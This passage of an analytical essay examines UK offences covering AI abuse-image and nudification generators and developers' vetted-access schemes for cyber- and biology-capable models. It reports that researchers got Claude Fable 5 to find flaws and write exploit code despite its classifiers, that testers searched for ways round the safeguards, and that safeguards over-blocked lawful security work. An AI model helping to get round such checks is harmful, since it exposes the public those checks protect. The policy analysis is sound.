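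Such counts depend partly on where analysts look, though that alone is unlikely to explain increases this large. The totals also don't separate images made with adapted models from those made with ordinary ones, which is a bigger limitation. Even if the new offence worked perfectly, it could have little effect on images made with ordinary models.

### The offence and its defences

Section 72 of the Act adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new section makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ..." child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to or connived at it is also guilty.

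A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence can cover a complete model, a small add-on file that changes what images a model generates, or a website that runs an adapted model for paying customers.

Under section 46A, a defendant can't escape liability by showing that the thing has some lawful use. The section also omits the word "primarily", which limits the older offence of selling console chips. Suppose a man trains an image model on 10,000 landscape paintings and 200 abuse images, so that it can produce both, and mostly uses it for landscapes. He seems to be guilty because abuse was one of the purposes he adapted the model for, even though it might pass a main-purpose test.

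The defendant has to prove any defence, and some defences apply only to certain acts.

| Defence | Making or adapting | Possessing | Supplying or offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time | No | Yes | No |
| Did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
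| Acted as a member of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ for the agency's functions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acted for the online safety functions of Ofcom, the communications regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Separate rules protect internet companies that only carry other people's data or store it briefly. They also protect a company that hosts users' files if it did not know a file was an abuse-image generator and removed it promptly after finding out. A website where hobbyists share image models would rely on this last protection.

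The offence covering adapted models has no general defence of having a legitimate reason, although the same Act provides one for a new Scottish offence of possessing guidance on making abuse images. A criminologist who keeps a copy of such guidance for research could rely on that defence in Scotland. If she downloaded an adapted model in England to study it, she would have to show that she was helping to prevent or detect crime, or that another listed defence applied.

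On 25 August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as not in force. Prosecutors can't charge anyone under it until it takes effect. Ministers set the starting date by regulation, and they have been bringing the Act into force in stages. IBTimes UK's *UK Government To Ban Porn Showing Choking and Depicting Incest Starting November* (2026) gave 6 November as the date for several pornography offences, so section 72's status may also have changed since August.

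### Does the offence apply to AI developers?

The factsheet states, "This offence will not criminalise AI developers," in answer to whether developers would be punished when offenders misuse their models. The wording of the Act mostly supports that answer.

Whether an image model is illegal depends on whether "made or adapted for use for" refers to purpose or only to capability. If capability were enough, almost any good image model would be illegal, since a determined user might get an abuse image out of it. Section 111 of the Act, which deals with safety testing, suggests that Parliament meant purpose. It distinguishes technology that someone may have "made or adapted for use" in creating illegal material from technology that "may be used to create" it. The second phrase would add nothing if the first already covered every capable model. A developer that builds a general-purpose image model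 with no thought of abuse therefore doesn't appear to make an abuse-image generator.

It is less clear how a court should establish the purpose. Section 77 of the Act, on running internet services that facilitate child abuse, expressly requires an intention to facilitate it. Section 99, on tools for making fake intimate images, refers to what a reasonable person would think. Section 72 mentions neither, so a court might look for the maker's intention or infer the purpose from the thing itself.

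These approaches will usually give the same answer. They could differ if a developer adapted a model to generate realistic adult nudes using unchecked pictures from the internet. If some of those pictures showed children, the model might readily produce abuse images. The developer would not have intended this, but an expert who examined only the model might conclude that someone had built it for abuse.

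The word "adapted" raises a similar problem. One programmer might remove an image model's safeguards because artists complain that it refuses to draw nudes, while another makes the same change for members of an abuse forum. The second has committed the offence and the first probably hasn't, even though their files are identical.

"Facilitating" extends the offence to things that can't make a picture on their own. A parent might train an add-on file on 30 holiday photographs so that an image model can draw their daughter in a bedtime story. An offender could make the same file from the same photographs, intending to combine it with a pornographic model to create an abuse-image generator. Testing what the files can do wouldn't distinguish the parent's innocent file from the offender's, because the two are identical.

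Image generators adapted for abuse are a clear case only when the adaptation itself shows its purpose. Training a model on thousands of abuse images is strong evidence of purpose. A likeness file or a model without safeguards may provide none, and a prosecutor would then need evidence about the person who made it, such as messages or the name of the forum where he posted it.

The assurance is also too broad if it means that a developer can never commit the offence. Some developers let customers adapt a model on the developer's computers. If a customer uses this service to create an abuse-image generator, the developer may possess it, and may supply it each time the customer uses it. The developer has a defence only if it didn't know and had no cause to suspect. It would struggle to prove that if its classifier had flagged the customer's training pictures and its staff had ignored the warning.

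The protection for companies that host files might not help the developer either, because it covers information "provided by a user". The customer provided the pictures, but the developer's computers produced the adapted model, so a court would have to decide whether the protection covers the model.

The factsheet summarises the offence as adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an abuse-image generator. It omits making one, which the Act also bans. This matters little in practice while offenders rely on other people's models, but a developer who built such a generator from scratch would also be guilty.

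Peers noticed that some of the wording was broad. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, recalled in March 2026 that they had spent some time in committee on the definition of a "thing". In the same debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the minister said the government's late amendments clarified the offence without changing the policy.

### Tools that make fake intimate images of adults

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a parallel offence for "nudification" tools, which can turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The offence came into force on 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years.

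The offence is to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of purported intimate images. The Act defines such a generator as a thing for "creating, or facilitating the creation of, purported intimate images". According to Helen Holder, a partner at the law firm Kangs, the image must appear to be a photograph or film of a person but must not be only a genuine one. The person must also, she says, look like an adult and seem to be in an intimate state.

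The offence differs from section 72 in three important ways:

- **Purpose.** A person supplies a thing for this use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so. A supplier who privately had something else in mind can still be guilty.
- **Precautions.** A supplier has a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make intimate images without consent.
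- **Possession.** Merely owning the tool is not an offence.

Nudification tools have a lawful use. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, creating a fake intimate image of another adult without consent became an offence on 6 February 2026. An adult can still legally make one of themselves, or of a partner who agrees. Ministers knew this when they proposed banning the tools. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the ban would cover all such generators, whether or not people used them with consent.

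Parliament therefore banned a type of tool that passes the most lenient version of the lawful-use test, but let suppliers defend themselves by showing how they prevent misuse. Suppose two companies run the same model, but one accepts any photograph while the other accepts only photographs of the customer and compares each one with a live video of the customer's face. Only the second company has much hope of proving the defence. Applying this law is closer to making a release decision than applying the older laws on devices was, since the result can depend on the safeguards and not just on the model.

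It is unclear how much a developer would have to do to meet the defence. "All reasonable steps" is a high standard, and someone could defeat a face check by holding up a convincing fake video. A developer that publishes a model's weights would find the standard especially hard to meet, because it can't check anyone's photographs afterwards. A court might have to consider whether hosting the model instead was a reasonable step.

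In October, the Home Office published guidance for police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The guidance is non-statutory, and courts will still have to decide what the offence's wording means. The law firm Osborne Clarke points out in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) that both this offence and the section 72 offence apply to companies as well as individuals.

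### A general-purpose service that makes illegal images

Dedicated nudification apps are fairly easy to identify. Grok, the general-purpose AI model on the social network X, was a much harder case. In early 2026 people used it to make sexualised images of real people, and many of those images had no lawful use. But the service also had plenty of lawful uses, such as explaining a news story or drawing a cat.

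The new generator offences were not in force at the time. If a similar service did the same thing today, the offence in section 99 would apply only if a reasonable person thought the company supplied it for making intimate images. The service's many other uses count against that conclusion. But the reasonable person has to consider all the circumstances, which presumably include how the company advertises the service, how many people use it to undress others, and whether the company kept running it unchanged after finding out.

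If the offence did apply, the company's precautions would be crucial. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, including 20,000 to undress a real person without consent. Without safeguards, it might make all 20,000 images, but a classifier that blocks 99% of these requests would reduce that to 200. A test based on the service's lawful uses gives the same answer in both cases, because 99.8% of the requests are for something else. The outcomes can differ under the defence in section 99, which might succeed for the company with the classifier even though its service still makes 200 of the images.

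Section 72 is less useful against a careless general-purpose service. A service that wasn't made or adapted for creating child abuse images doesn't count as an abuse-image generator just because it creates some. Section 99 doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only images that appear to be of adults. Oddly, a company that neglects its safeguards may therefore be easier to convict over fake nudes of adults than over abuse images of children, although the second crime is more serious and the offence covering tools for it carries a longer sentence.

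Prosecutors could still consider the general offences of assisting crime, especially if the company knew about a particular user and kept serving them. The user is guilty of making the image in any case. Ministers can also put pressure on the company. On 12 January 2026 the technology secretary announced plans to make creating and requesting non-consensual intimate images priority offences under the Online Safety Act. According to Hanson and Levitt, this means platforms must take measures to prevent users from encountering such content.

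As with other hosted models, the lawful-use test gives a sensible result here only if it is applied to each request. The company can refuse to make an abuse image and still generate lawful ones.

Applying the test to requests is still difficult when a customer asks the service to undress an adult in a photograph. The request can be lawful, because the person shown may be the customer or a consenting partner, and the service can't tell from the wording whether that is so. Consent is irrelevant for images of child abuse, so this uncertainty doesn't arise once the service recognises such a request.

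### Police officers and safety testers

Even a model built solely to make child abuse images has some legitimate uses. Police officers who seize one have to keep it as evidence, and may need to run it to prove what it does. The crime-prevention defence protects them and the lawyers who handle the model for a trial. The model therefore passes the most lenient reading of the lawful-use test, and it is hard to imagine an AI capability that would fail it.

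Safety testers need access too. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords in November 2025 that AI developers and public safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" when they tested models. According to the debate record published by Parallel Parliament, testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images while checking whether a model could make abuse images.

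Parliament responded with section 111, which lets ministers make regulations giving authorised testers a defence. The testers may investigate whether someone built a thing to make illegal material, or whether an ordinary model can be used to make it. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation and make it an offence to break them. They can also charge a fee for an authorisation, and suspend or withdraw it.

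This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only after ministers have made the regulations, with Parliament's approval, and then authorised that tester. Until then, a developer would have to rely on the ordinary defences. It could argue that it was testing its model to prevent crime, but it would have to prove this, and a cautious company might prefer not to run the test. The law would then make it harder to discover before release that a model was dangerous.

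Ministers can use the power for the offence in section 72, but not for the one in section 99 unless they first amend the list of offences the power covers. This limit matters less because possessing a nudification tool isn't a crime, and the list already includes the offence of creating fake intimate images. But testers sometimes adapt a model themselves to see how easily an offender could do it. A tester who made a nudification tool this way would need to rely on the general defence of preventing crime.

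The lawful-use test could exclude uses that exist only because of the crime, such as police examination of abuse-image generators. That would give the right answer for these models, but it would also exclude much of the security testing that keeps computers safe, because testers often run criminals' software only to learn how to stop it.

Parliament kept the general ban and exempted particular people for particular purposes. For the testers, this amounts to vetted access, with the government instead of the developer deciding whom to admit. This approach works for abuse-image generators because only a few people have a good reason to use them, and the public loses nothing if everyone else cannot use them.

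## AI models that find and exploit software flaws

Every organisation that depends on software has a good reason to look for flaws in it, whereas only a few people have a good reason to run an abuse-image generator. But intruders look for the same software flaws in the same way.

Suppose one page of a hospital's records system does not check whether the person asking for a file is allowed to see it. A security tester reads the program until she notices the missing check, then tests whether the flaw is real by trying to open a file that should be closed to her. A thief would take the same steps until the file opened. The tester needs to try opening the file because many apparent flaws turn out to be harmless, and because the hospital will want to know that the same attempt fails after it repairs the page.

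An AI model that can find and exploit software flaws clearly passes the lawful-use test, because security teams do this work every day. It can easily pass the main-purpose test too. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, for example, it described the model as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributed its skill to general improvement. Even when a model passes both tests, its developer still has to decide who should have it.

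### Anthropic's releases in 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Willison (2026), an independent developer writing the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, described it as a general-purpose model similar to one Anthropic already sold. Anthropic thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Its Project Glasswing programme gave about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, access to the model so that they could repair important software before anyone else had a comparable one.

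In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced that it had added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, many of them in power, water and healthcare. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

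One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the company had been waiting for safeguards that were both strong and precise, then decided to release the model with safeguards that were strong but not yet precise. It admitted that Fable's safeguards were stricter than ideal.

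Fable's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead, and the user gets a notice. This happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. With the classifiers on and nobody trying to evade them, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive skill. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way round the safeguards, although Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief trial.

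On the same day, Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also began keeping all requests to both models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no quick way to check nationality. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws despite the classifiers and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The government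 lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic described Fable's answers as routine defensive work, so their lawful use was not at issue. Its defence was about marginal risk, arguing that the answers added nothing to what people could already get elsewhere. It then proposed a scale for judging such failures, which does not include lawful use as a factor. On this scale, a failure is more serious if it takes the user further beyond existing tools, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort to turn into an attack, or is easier for others to discover.

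A lenient lawful-use test would allow any request that could be lawful, but by Anthropic's account, its classifiers allowed a request to Fable only if it looked clearly safe. Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones, and blocked the ambiguous ones even though they might have been defensive. It also deliberately blocked some requests that it knew were probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

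Anthropic has since relaxed this in one respect. Anyone can now use Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 to search source code, the program as its authors wrote it, for flaws. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 is still meant to block the other dual-use work that was blocked before. A company's staff can read its source code but outsiders usually can't, so searching it is more useful to defenders, except in open-source software, which anyone can read.

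In August, Anthropic tried giving customers the results of Mythos's work without access to the model. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a business can have Mythos scan code it owns and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers can't instruct Mythos directly, so they can't ask it to write an attack. Similarly, a locksmith can test the locks on a house without selling the owner a set of picks. Anthropic's service still depends on customers submitting only their own code, because an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's.

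The 5.2 versions, which Anthropic released on 9 November, keep the division between Fable and Mythos. Security teams apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic had expanded in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None for organisations |
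| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

An individual needs government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Red teams, which imitate attackers with the owner's permission, have to show more. A small testing firm, for example, needs evidence of recent work for a client and at least two testers with recognised certificates. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

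These checks provide information that a classifier can't get from the text of a request. English prosecutors applying section 3A, the offence covering hacking tools, also consider whether a supplier sent a tool only to vetted professionals. But vetting a tester once doesn't prove that she has permission for each later job, so Anthropic also keeps records of what approved users do.

### How good the models are

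The case for restricting Mythos depends on how much better it is than the tools intruders already have. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reached different conclusions about its ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

The research group combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index of how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found the two models nearly equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests. Anthropic had also seen scores close to the maximum, and worked with outside researchers on two harder tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives the model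 a description of each of 41 known flaws in a browser component and awards up to 16 points according to how much control the model gains.

Three other tests give an idea of the range:

| Test | What the model has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a whole simulated operation in one attempt | Mythos 5: 36.7%; Mythos Preview: 29.2%; Opus 4.8: 16.6% |
| Cooling Tower | Carry out every stage of an attack on a simulated network | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts; other models: none |
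| SCONE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in 405 programs that handle cryptocurrency, with up to eight attempts each | Mythos Preview: 100% |

Only one of the roughly fifteen sets of tests was explicitly about defence. The index therefore measures how useful a model would be to an attacker. It is also the best available evidence of how useful the model would be to a professional tester.

The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on searching with older models. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring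 data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantage in finding flaws might be that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

These findings lend some support to letting everyone search source code for flaws while restricting exploitation. If widely available models can already find most flaws, blocking Fable from doing so burdens defenders and barely slows attackers. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but, by Anthropic's account, still "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's tests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is even better at finding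 flaws, according to Anthropic's own results.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI chose to admit more people sooner. On 5 February 2026, it launched a programme that gives security professionals fuller use of its models (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes automated identity checks for individuals and a more limited arrangement for organisations. When OpenAI added more tiers in April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted its approach with Anthropic's "more restrictive rollout".

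The April expansion included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained further for defensive work. It refuses fewer lawful security requests and can analyse programs without their source code. Its main purpose is lawful, so it passes even the main-purpose test, but a thief would still prefer it to the ordinary version because it refuses less.

By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malicious software and checking repairs. A small group could also use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised break-in tests, with stronger verification and closer monitoring. From June, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to protect their accounts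 against password theft, since a thief who took over a verified account would inherit its permissions.

OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests. The first was for a working demonstration of a published flaw. The ordinary model refused or offered safer help, such as a program that checks for affected versions. The model for verified users wrote the demonstration and tried it on a practice system. The second request was to try the demonstration on a live website. The model for verified users declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead. Nothing in this request showed whether the website's owner had agreed, so OpenAI had to rely on what it knew about the user.

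OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5. It did not intend the model to be much more capable, or expect it to do better on every test. As with Fable and Mythos, the access levels therefore offered roughly the same capability and differed mostly in who could use how much of it.

### What verified users still can't do

Both companies refuse some requests from people they have checked. These refusals look like the lawful-use test applied to single requests, and Anthropic has come close to describing them that way. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the help page for an earlier form of its verification programme, divided blocked work into two categories. Work with legitimate defensive applications, such as exploiting a flaw, was "high risk dual use", and verified users could have the block lifted. Work with "little to no legitimate defensive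 application", such as writing ransomware, was prohibited for everyone in the programme. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until they pay.)

"Little to no" is looser than "no", so this is the substantial-use reading rather than the most lenient one. Even so, authorised testers have a use for several of the things that the companies have refused:

| Refused to verified users | By whom | Could an authorised tester need it? |
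|---|---|---|
| Copying out large amounts of data | Anthropic, before October | Yes, to see whether anyone notices |
| Writing ransomware | Anthropic, before October | Sometimes, though a harmless imitation may be enough |
| Stealing passwords or hiding from defenders | OpenAI, below its top level in May | Yes, a realistic test may include both |
| Overloading a service until it stops | Anthropic, in every tier | Yes, owners pay for such tests |
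| Extortion | Anthropic, in every tier | No |

Extortion is a crime by definition, so asking whether it has a lawful use gives the right answer but adds nothing. The other entries are techniques, which can be lawful when the system's owner agrees. Anthropic recognised this in an earlier update to its usage policy, which supported finding flaws "with the system owner's consent". A company that refuses a technique to everyone must therefore have a reason other than the lack of a lawful use. For example, it may weigh benefit against harm and judge that few testers need the technique, that they can do the work without AI, or that a mistake about one user would do great harm.

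The terms of access have also changed. In September, Anthropic's e-mail *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) limited one customer's approval to the uses the customer had described. Anthropic still blocked software for controlling computers after a break-in, which professional red teams commonly use. A month later it opened Red Team Access, which covers imitating attackers and developing offensive tools. The lawful uses of those tools had not changed in that month, but Anthropic had introduced stricter checks on the people who wanted them.

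The company also bars any request with "stated malicious intent", in every tier. Unlike a ban on a technique, this rule depends on what the user says about her purpose. A verified tester may ask Claude to confirm a flaw, but not if she adds that she wants to ruin a former employer. *Jones*, the case of the Blackpool shopkeeper, also depended on what people said about otherwise ordinary goods. The rule will catch only criminals careless enough to state their intent.

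### Who gets to defend themselves

The main objection to vetted access is that private companies decide who may use the best means of defence. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reported concern that important findings were staying within a few large companies because Glasswing partners had to keep them confidential. Anthropic replied that the partners had asked for the confidentiality, and changed the agreements to let them share their findings. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* said that users needed both approval and "a hefty wallet", and that the gap between rich and poor defenders had widened.

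Anthropic's best answer is that its first partners maintained software that many others use. When one of them fixes a flaw in a web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who could never have afforded Mythos. But this doesn't protect a hospital's own booking system, which no Glasswing partner has reason to examine.

Access has since become easier. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. It aims to answer Red Team applications within two weeks, but these have been taking longer. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 costs a fifth less than Mythos 5. In October, Anthropic (2026) also began offering free scans to open-source projects.

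Anthropic still makes the decisions. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and a rejected applicant can only apply to it again. An October version of its help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists some reasons for refusing an organisation, including the laws of the country where it operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. These concerns are reasonable, but an honest security firm may be unable to do anything about them.

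Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together, so a British electricity company that wants this tier needs approval from a foreign company, which consults a foreign government. Techzine reported that some Glasswing participants kept Mythos Preview after the June export controls, but that others, such as the European Union's cybersecurity agency, did not.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares verification with the checks that American banks must make on their customers. The comparison fits the checks themselves, since both tie risky activity to a known person. But legislators imposed the banks' duties, while Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules and can change them quickly. The British scheme for people who test AI models for illegal images is closer to the banking rules, because ministers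 need Parliament's approval for the regulations.

Another objection is that the safeguards block lawful work. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that they blocked a discussion with Claude about a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) that was attacking users of Anthropic's own coding tool. Anthropic admits that such mistakes happen, even to verified users, and says it is working to reduce them.

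Its figure of less than 5% of sessions shows that ordinary users rarely notice the safeguards, but not how often security professionals do, because most people never ask about security. If 3% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the average would still be well below 5%. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its general models "block most cyber work".

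### Is the delay worth it?

Restricting a model protects people only while intruders can't get a similar one elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, as early as December 2026, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. Mythos's advantage in finding flaws may have been small from the start. Epoch AI cites a security company's claim that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

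Anthropic has never presented the restriction as permanent. The restriction was meant to let defenders repair their software first, so its success depends on how they used the time. By June the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. One of them, the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimated that models of this kind had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

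But a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Anthropic wrote in June that people could not verify and repair flaws as fast as the models found them. A long list of unrepaired flaws is worth stealing, so there was a reasonable case for the early confidentiality rules. When it launched the free scans in October, the company conceded that Glasswing had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This admission is fairly strong evidence, because Anthropic had an incentive to describe its own programme as a success.

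The result suggests that the policy needs to include repairing flaws as well as vetting users, and that money for repairs may now be worth more than access for another hundred organisations. If another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, intruders will be able to use it without passing an identity check, and defenders will be protected only by the repairs they have already made. The result doesn't show that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, because intruders would have gained the same ability to exploit flaws when even fewer had been repaired.

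## AI models for biology, and models whose weights are published

Withholding a hacking model gives software companies time to fix their programs. Protecting people against a new disease takes longer, because a vaccine takes months or years to develop and then has to reach each person. A misused biology model could therefore do far more harm than a misused hacking model, but scientists need much of the same knowledge to make vaccines. Governments faced this problem with germs and poisons long before AI, and they wrote a kind of lawful-use test into two treaties.

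### Germs, poisons and peaceful purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. *CWC Article by Article*, a US government analysis, summarises the convention as banning countries from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. The convention also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

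English criminal law contains almost the same words. Section 1 of the Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, to develop, produce or keep an agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no such justification. The judges in the incitement cases never clearly adopted a lawful-use test, but Parliament enacted one for germs. (An AI model is neither an agent nor a toxin, so publishing one doesn't break this section, however good the model is at virology.)

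Although the wording seems close to the most lenient reading of the lawful-use test, it is stricter in practice because the owner has to justify the amount as well as the substance. Doctors inject minute doses of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to relax muscle spasms. A hospital can justify a few vials but not a barrel, even though each drop might in theory treat somebody.

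The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, classifies toxic chemicals by their intended purpose. The treaty text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a Swedish disarmament institute, counts all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. A waterworks may therefore keep a tank of chlorine to purify drinking water, but the same chlorine would be a chemical weapon if an army kept it to gas enemy soldiers.

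The convention also lists chemicals in three schedules. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for students who act as delegates, describes Schedule 1 chemicals as toxic chemicals with "little or no peaceful purpose", developed or used primarily as weapons. Even these have some lawful uses. Food laboratories need samples of saxitoxin, a poison that builds up in shellfish, to check that seafood is safe. One of the nitrogen mustards on the list was an early cancer drug.

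The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains how the convention allows for such uses. A member country may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not pass them on to a third country, and the total may not exceed one tonne at any time. A tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people, but it is far less than the tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union each stockpiled.

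Banning a list of substances outright would have been simpler to enforce, but the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the negotiators chose to judge types and quantities instead because a ban would have stopped work on medicines and vaccines. A rule about purpose also covers agents that nobody has discovered yet, which a list can't do. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's chemical weapons authority, NACWC, notes that the chemical convention commits its members to encouraging peaceful chemistry as well as preventing weapons.

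Purpose is hard to see from outside, so quantity serves partly as evidence of it. An inspector who finds 50 tonnes of a chemical at a laboratory that needs 50 grams can infer that it isn't all for the laboratory's work. Quantity is weaker evidence in biology, because organisms multiply and a weapons programme may need only a small sample to begin. The encyclopedia article also notes that relying on intent blurs the line between defensive and offensive research. A government that grows a pathogen to test a vaccine and one that grows it to test a weapon may do the same things for months.

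Quantity is even less useful for judging AI models. A model's help with virology can't be measured in grams, and a file of weights is easy to copy. The closest equivalents are probably how much help the model gives and how many people can get it. A developer that hosts its model can limit both, while one that publishes the weights is more like a country that sends unlimited amounts of a Schedule 1 chemical to anyone who requests it, without asking what it's for.

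### Why Fable 5 turned away most biology questions

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it decided this was no longer enough, partly because of a test involving gene therapy. Adeno-associated viruses are simple viruses that doctors use to carry genes into a patient's cells. In the test, several AI models received altered versions of such a virus and predicted how each change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had developed these versions but not published the results, so the models could not have looked them up.

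Anthropic reported that its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, predicted viral shell assembly better than sophisticated models built for work on proteins, despite not being trained for the task. This ability could help gene therapy, but Anthropic worried that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. It also acknowledged that shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting. Designing a working virus takes more than predicting this trait well, so the test is better evidence of a general skill than of a specific danger.

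As with hacking, nobody had built this ability for crime, so a main-purpose test would not have caught it. Anthropic relies instead on two thresholds for how much a model can help someone make chemical or biological weapons:

- **CB-1.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
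- **CB-2.** The model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a *new* weapon of that kind.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it finds it hard to be fully confident of this. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for its earlier models. The model was weak at producing open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors, but it could probably still speed up an expert team and improve the team's chances of success.

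Some of the evidence came from very small trials. For example, five teams of three people worked on a biological scenario, and a chemical trial compared seven chemists who could use the model with three who had only the internet. Trials this small can reveal a large effect, or particular things a model does well, but not precisely how close the model is to a threshold.

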